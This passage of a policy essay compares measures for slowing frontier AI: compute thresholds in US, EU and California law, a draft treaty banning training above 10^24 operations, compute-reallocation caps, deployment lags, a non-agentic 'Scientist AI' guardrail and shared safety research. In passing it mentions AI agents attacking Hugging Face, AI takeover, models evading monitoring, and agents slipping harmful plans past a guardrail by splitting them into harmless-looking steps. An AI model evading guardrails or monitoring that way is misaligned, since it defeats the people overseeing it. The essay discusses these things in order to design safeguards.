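Governments had already chosen a simpler measure, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 reporting order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses a systemic risk, unless its developer shows otherwise. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety disclosures and incident reports, also sets its threshold at 10^26.

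Developers can calculate a model's training compute before they start. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. Until recently, models trained with more compute were usually more capable. When Biden signed the order, 10^26 was above outside estimates for every existing model, including about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so it affected only future systems. The European limit was low enough to include GPT-4. Neither number marks a known boundary between safe and dangerous models, but both are easy to remember. Sceptics could accept them because exceeding either limit only brought extra duties, such as reporting.

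The thresholds soon became outdated. In January 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws assumed AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer. In early March, Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as saying Anthropic had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

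On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations each to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributes much of recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of the 10^26 threshold.

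Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

Lowering the threshold once would not solve the problem for long. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and 10^24 in about four and a half. Models under a fixed limit could therefore become more capable each year. The European Commission can change its threshold, but developers would argue over every change.

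### A treaty built on compute caps

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty of November 2025 uses compute thresholds to stop development rather than to trigger duties, as the laws do. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and have inspectors monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility.

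At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 and about five years to reach 10^24, so an owner with a cluster too small to register could not break the ban quickly. Someone who hid 160 chips could break it in six months, so the treaty also requires governments to track chips.

The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better algorithms could make the limit useless. Inspectors would find it much harder to discover what a researcher had worked out on paper than to count chips in a building.

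Anthropic's disclosure makes the treaty's task harder. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argues that if frontier models need so little compute, agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters may already be close to failing. A reply notes that McCandlish said only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones could have used more. Even a model trained with 10^25 operations would be at ten times the treaty's limit, so the draft is less outdated than the laws. A worried government could accept its limit as a cautious starting point, but a sceptical one would have to give up nearly all new frontier models and would probably sign only for one of the other reasons Scher and colleagues give, such as fear of mass unemployment.

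### Limiting what developers use their chips for

Another way to slow AI is to limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), this share falls from 64% to 19%, and the company uses most of the freed chips to serve customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect this delay to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

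A percentage cap is as simple as a perplexity limit and covers both pretraining and RL. It would also suit sceptics better than a halt, because companies could earn money from the chips they took away from research. But a cap of 15% would let a company with ten times as many chips as its rival do ten times as much research, so smaller companies might see it as a way to keep them behind.

Companies would also have to agree on what counts as capabilities research, since work on reliability may improve both safety and the product. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that ordinary audits could not verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to cheat, but they think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

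Another option is a lag, which would require companies to wait several months before using a new model for AI research. Kaplan says his measures could support a similar proposal by Amodei. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a compute cap about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

A company could break either rule on unmonitored chips, so Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to start by reporting how they use their chips and letting auditors check the reports. This reporting can begin before there is agreement on a limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators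 monitor such measures.

### An AI that explains but does not act

Developers could also agree on what kind of AI to build. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending emails or running code. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. If the data supported several theories, the system would consider them all instead of confidently picking one. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

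A Scientist AI could help people do research, or act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before each action an agent took, the guardrail would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the probability was too high. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A guardrail that catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others would prevent nine dangerous actions and interrupt about 1,000 harmless ones. A worried developer would probably accept this trade-off, and a sceptic might too if the dangerous actions included deleting customers' files.

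A "no agents" limit targets a real danger, since agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It sounds like the sort of bright line that Schelling recommended, but it is blurred in practice because someone could write a program that repeatedly asks a Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal and carries out the answer. The whole system would then be an agent, even though the Scientist AI had no goals. Rivals would need to inspect how a company used its Scientist AI, as well as how it worked.

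A Scientist AI might also be less safe or less useful than Bengio and colleagues hope. A guardrail might miss an unfamiliar kind of harm, or a dangerous plan that an agent had divided into harmless-looking steps. Developers have built a large business on agents, so they would have to give up existing products as well as future ones. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs when it expected to sell a more profitable substitute, but developers do not yet have a substitute for agents.

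### Agreeing on research first

Developers could agree more easily on what to study. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, including researchers from leading American AI companies and Chinese universities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It argues that rivals can gain by cooperating on some safety problems, as competing aircraft manufacturers do.

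The document doesn't limit what anyone may build, so a sceptic can support it without giving up much. A company could also cite its safety research as a reason to keep racing. But if rivals jointly developed a reliable way to detect when a model evades monitoring, they could use it as the milestone for moving past a limit, which the perplexity proposal lacks. In July 2025, researchers from rival companies jointly urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, which could mean giving up more efficient methods that people can't follow.

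### The cost of going first

A developer that adopted any of these measures alone would bear costs that its rivals did not.

| Measure | What the developer would give up alone |
|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Better pretrained models, and secrecy about its progress |
| Limit of 10^24 operations | Nearly all new frontier models |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Most of its research speed, partly offset by sales |
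| Lag before using new models for research | The help of its best models for several months |
| Scientist AI instead of agents | Its income from agents |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Speed, computing power and some harmless actions |
| Joint safety research | Staff time and some trade secrets |

Companies have accepted some of these costs without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and both companies published figures they would normally have kept secret. A guardrail might eventually recover its cost if banks and other customers preferred agents that had one. Customers would have less reason to pay a company extra for staying within a perplexity limit or a compute cap, because the lower risk of catastrophe would benefit everyone, including its rivals' customers.
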